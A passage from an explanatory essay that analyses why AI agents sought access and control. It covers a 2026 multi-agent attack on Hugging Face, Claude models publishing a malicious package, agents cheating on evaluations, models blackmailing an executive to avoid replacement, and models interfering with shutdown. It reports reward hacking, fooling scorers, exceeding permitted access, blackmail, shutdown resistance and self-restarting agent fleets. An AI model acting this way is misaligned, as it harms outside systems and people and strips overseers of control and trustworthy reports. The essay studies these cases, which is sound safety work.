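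This indifference counts against the idea that the agents shared a hostile character of the kind emergent misalignment can produce, since they showed no sign of wanting to hurt or dominate anyone. It also counts against a careful plan to take control, because we would expect agents with such a plan to pay attention to people, their main obstacle.

Cotra considers the indifference fragile. She does not think the agents lacked the ability to deceive investigators, since the same models work as chatbots and know a great deal about people. The agents took the ideas for their projects from the ExploitGym paper, and she thinks that if it had described human reviewers, the agents would probably have made an equally ambitious effort to deceive them. This is speculation, but it follows from the explanation that the agents wanted a passing score, because they would then deceive whoever they thought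 awarded it.

### What OpenAI's training had rewarded

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

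OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces some of these patterns to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of parts of the computer it was not supposed to reach, changed the time, and also received a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on.

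The agents had therefore learned to cheat at least partly because training rewarded cheating, which is a case of reward misspecification. OpenAI gives a different explanation for the unauthorised communication. It trains some agents to work in teams through an approved tool, and it believes that agents generalised from this and began to collaborate in other settings. Training then reinforced that habit too, and the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the same run.

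But training could not have rewarded the whole attack, because the agents had never done anything like it. Cotra compares them to people, who have instincts from evolution and also a general ability to plan, which they can use for aims that evolution never selected for. On her account, training gave the agents some specific habits, such as looking for message boards, and a general ability to pursue a goal over several days. *The Hugging Face Incident*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July, before the investigation, offers a similar explanation. It argues that training in practical tasks leads an AI to want several things at once: success at its current task, the kinds of action that brought success before, and capabilities that make it more successful in general.

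The setting also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. A fall that large is hard to explain if the model has one fixed goal that it pursues by the same means everywhere, and easier to explain if it has several learned tendencies and the instructions affect which of them it acts on.

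Some commentators suggested that a hacking test had put the agents in a criminal frame of mind. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more. She points out that OpenAI also describes an agent that broke out of its restrictions and cheated on a biology task, which was impossible because a necessary tool did not work or did not exist. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give the same model different kinds of impossible task, but OpenAI has withdrawn the research model from use.

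### How reliable the investigation is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They could not read most of this text themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that its summaries may make the agents' reasoning look more charitable, or their cooperation more impressive, than it was. This weakens the evidence for altruism in particular, because much of that evidence is quotations the model chose.

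GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers did not notice it lying to them, but they say they might have missed a lie. They could not question the research model.

The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. METR accepted no payment, but it used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

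Despite these limits, the existence of the message board and the agents' long effort to fool a scorer are well established, because thousands of messages and actions support both. The limits leave much more doubt about how much the agents cared about one another.

### Reckless pursuit of a task at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Each model was working alone on a hacking exercise with a fictional target. It had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

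In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service and stopped looking for money. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

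The search for money is a clear example of an instrumental goal. Nothing in the exercise mentioned money, and the model looked for it only to get a phone number. It stopped looking once it had another way to register, which an AI that valued wealth for its own sake would have had no reason to do.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish the task, and that its reasoning had been biased. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed pieces of this evidence separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised such evidence only about 1 per cent of the time.

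Anthropic also reran parts of the exercise with changes. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might be doing harm, but hardly changed its behaviour. Only a plain statement that a system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 per cent of attempts.

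Another change was to remind the model which systems it could interact with. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. None of the three explanations clearly predicts this difference. The difference suggests that the model tended to continue what it was already doing, which is a simpler tendency than pursuing a goal.

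Other Claude models behaved somewhat differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the fictional target had the same name. It became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it identified the systems as real. It may have stopped by chance, because it carried on in most attempts when Anthropic reran that part of the exercise.

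Anthropic found no coordination with other agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done. Its evidence on honesty is less clear. When asked during the exercise whether it might be doing real harm, Claude Mythos 5 said yes 27 per cent of the time if it was told that nobody would read the answer, and 13 per cent otherwise. The effect is small, but it suggests that the model's stated beliefs depended partly on whether it thought anyone would read them. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the model's statements that it believed it was in a simulation. The company now says it should have been more cautious. The same caution applies to the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents.

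This is a company's assessment of its own products. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Cheating on difficult tasks

A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already found signs of similar motives. It assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside an AI company without its knowledge or control, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", often in elaborate ways that METR did not think humans would consider.

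According to 80,000 Hours, agents have a possible motive for a rogue deployment because more computing power would help them with difficult tasks. It adds that companies train agents to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, which is not the same as solving it. An agent that aims to convince people would treat human checks as obstacles even if it did not want power for its own sake.

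Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast about one agent that accidentally crashed part of the system METR was using to give it tasks. It then spent a few hours trying to hack into METR to get the system running again so that it could continue the test. She considers the Hugging Face incident more worrying because the agents worked together and some of their projects could have taken weeks to succeed.

### Controlled tests of blackmail and shutdown

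Researchers also use controlled tests, in which they can change one detail and see whether an agent acts differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known version, the model discovered that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The company's new aims also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

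When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed the executive. This fits instrumental reasoning, since the models had nothing left to protect. But some models still blackmailed him when their replacement would have shared their goal, though several did so less often. The goal would have survived without them, so protecting it was not a good reason to avoid replacement.

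The remaining blackmail could come from a learned dislike of being replaced, or from imitation of stories in which threatened machines fight back. The scenario resembled such a story, because it gave the model a threat, a secret and very little else to work with. The researchers also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1 per cent of the time when it said it thought the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it said it thought it was being tested. So the model was not simply producing the behaviour it thought its testers were looking for. However, these figures rely on what the model said it believed, and Anthropic's later work on Claude Mythos 5 gives us reason to treat such statements with care.

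Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested in 2025 whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would cause their computer to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

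Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation, that the instructions were unclear. The models had instructions to finish the problems and a warning about the shutdown, and might have treated the problems as more important. When the researchers told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the interference stopped. If the models had been pursuing survival for its own sake, that instruction should have made much less difference.

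Palisade later tested more models with different instructions. Some, including Grok 4, interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in some conditions up to 97 per cent of the time. Unclear instructions therefore do not explain every case. But the results varied greatly with the wording, which is more consistent with a learned drive to finish tasks than with a stable desire to stay running.

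If that drive comes from training that rewards success at tasks, models with more of this training should show more instrumental behaviour. Yufei He and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) by giving language models tasks that offered opportunities to do things such as copy themselves or avoid oversight. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly on reasoning tasks did such things in about 43 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for models trained mainly on human ratings of their answers.

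This difference supports the pessimists' view that reinforcement learning makes models more willing to seek power as a means. But the models also differed in size, developer and training data, any of which could have contributed. Most of the evidence came from text in which a model described or chose an action but didn't have to carry it out. A stronger experiment would train two copies of the same model, one in each way, and give both real tools.

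Anthropic's tests of newer models in 2026 come closer to real use. In one simulated exercise, the only solution lay outside the systems the models were permitted to use. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released later, behaved similarly in about 30 per cent. In a simulated version of the Python incident, the two later models did harm only after correctly saying that they were in a simulation. Their lower rates are encouraging, but these tests don't show how they would treat a real system that they mistook for a simulated one.

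### Whether any agent wanted lasting power

None of the cases clearly shows an agent with a lasting wish for power. Such an agent would keep seeking control when control no longer helped with the task, or would try to preserve its control for the future.

In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent assigned work to many of the others. It hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the program it had to attack, but it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents that were still running decided to wait or reported the problem on the message board. They often thought about how much of their budget remained, and the investigators don't describe any plans the agents had for after the test. This suggests that the agents wanted access for as long as it might help them get a passing score.

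Some later evidence is more worrying. Between 13 and 19 July, after most of the agents in the investigation had stopped, others gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. According to Cotra, OpenAI's report shows that agents based on a different model found the old messages and built on the earlier agents' work. Patel also cites Hugging Face's technical report, which describes a fleet of agent programs, running on 11 machines, that could restart themselves after being deleted.

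These agents did make their control harder to take away, and the project lasted longer than many of the agents that began it. No individual agent needed a lasting goal for this to happen. Each new agent had its own task and found a message board full of tools, requests and unfinished plans. A group can preserve an aim this way even if its members stop after a few days, much as an organisation can outlast its employees. The argument for disempowerment usually assumes that one system holds on to its goal, but in this incident the aim persisted through a group whose members changed.

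Cotra expects future agents that are slightly more capable to have strong reasons to start unmonitored copies of themselves, if they can, because the copies could work on the same problems without a budget limit. She thinks a group of these copies might eventually make its own survival and growth its main purpose. The agents of July 2026 took extraordinary steps to gain access and information, but the best-supported explanation is that most of them did so to pass a test.
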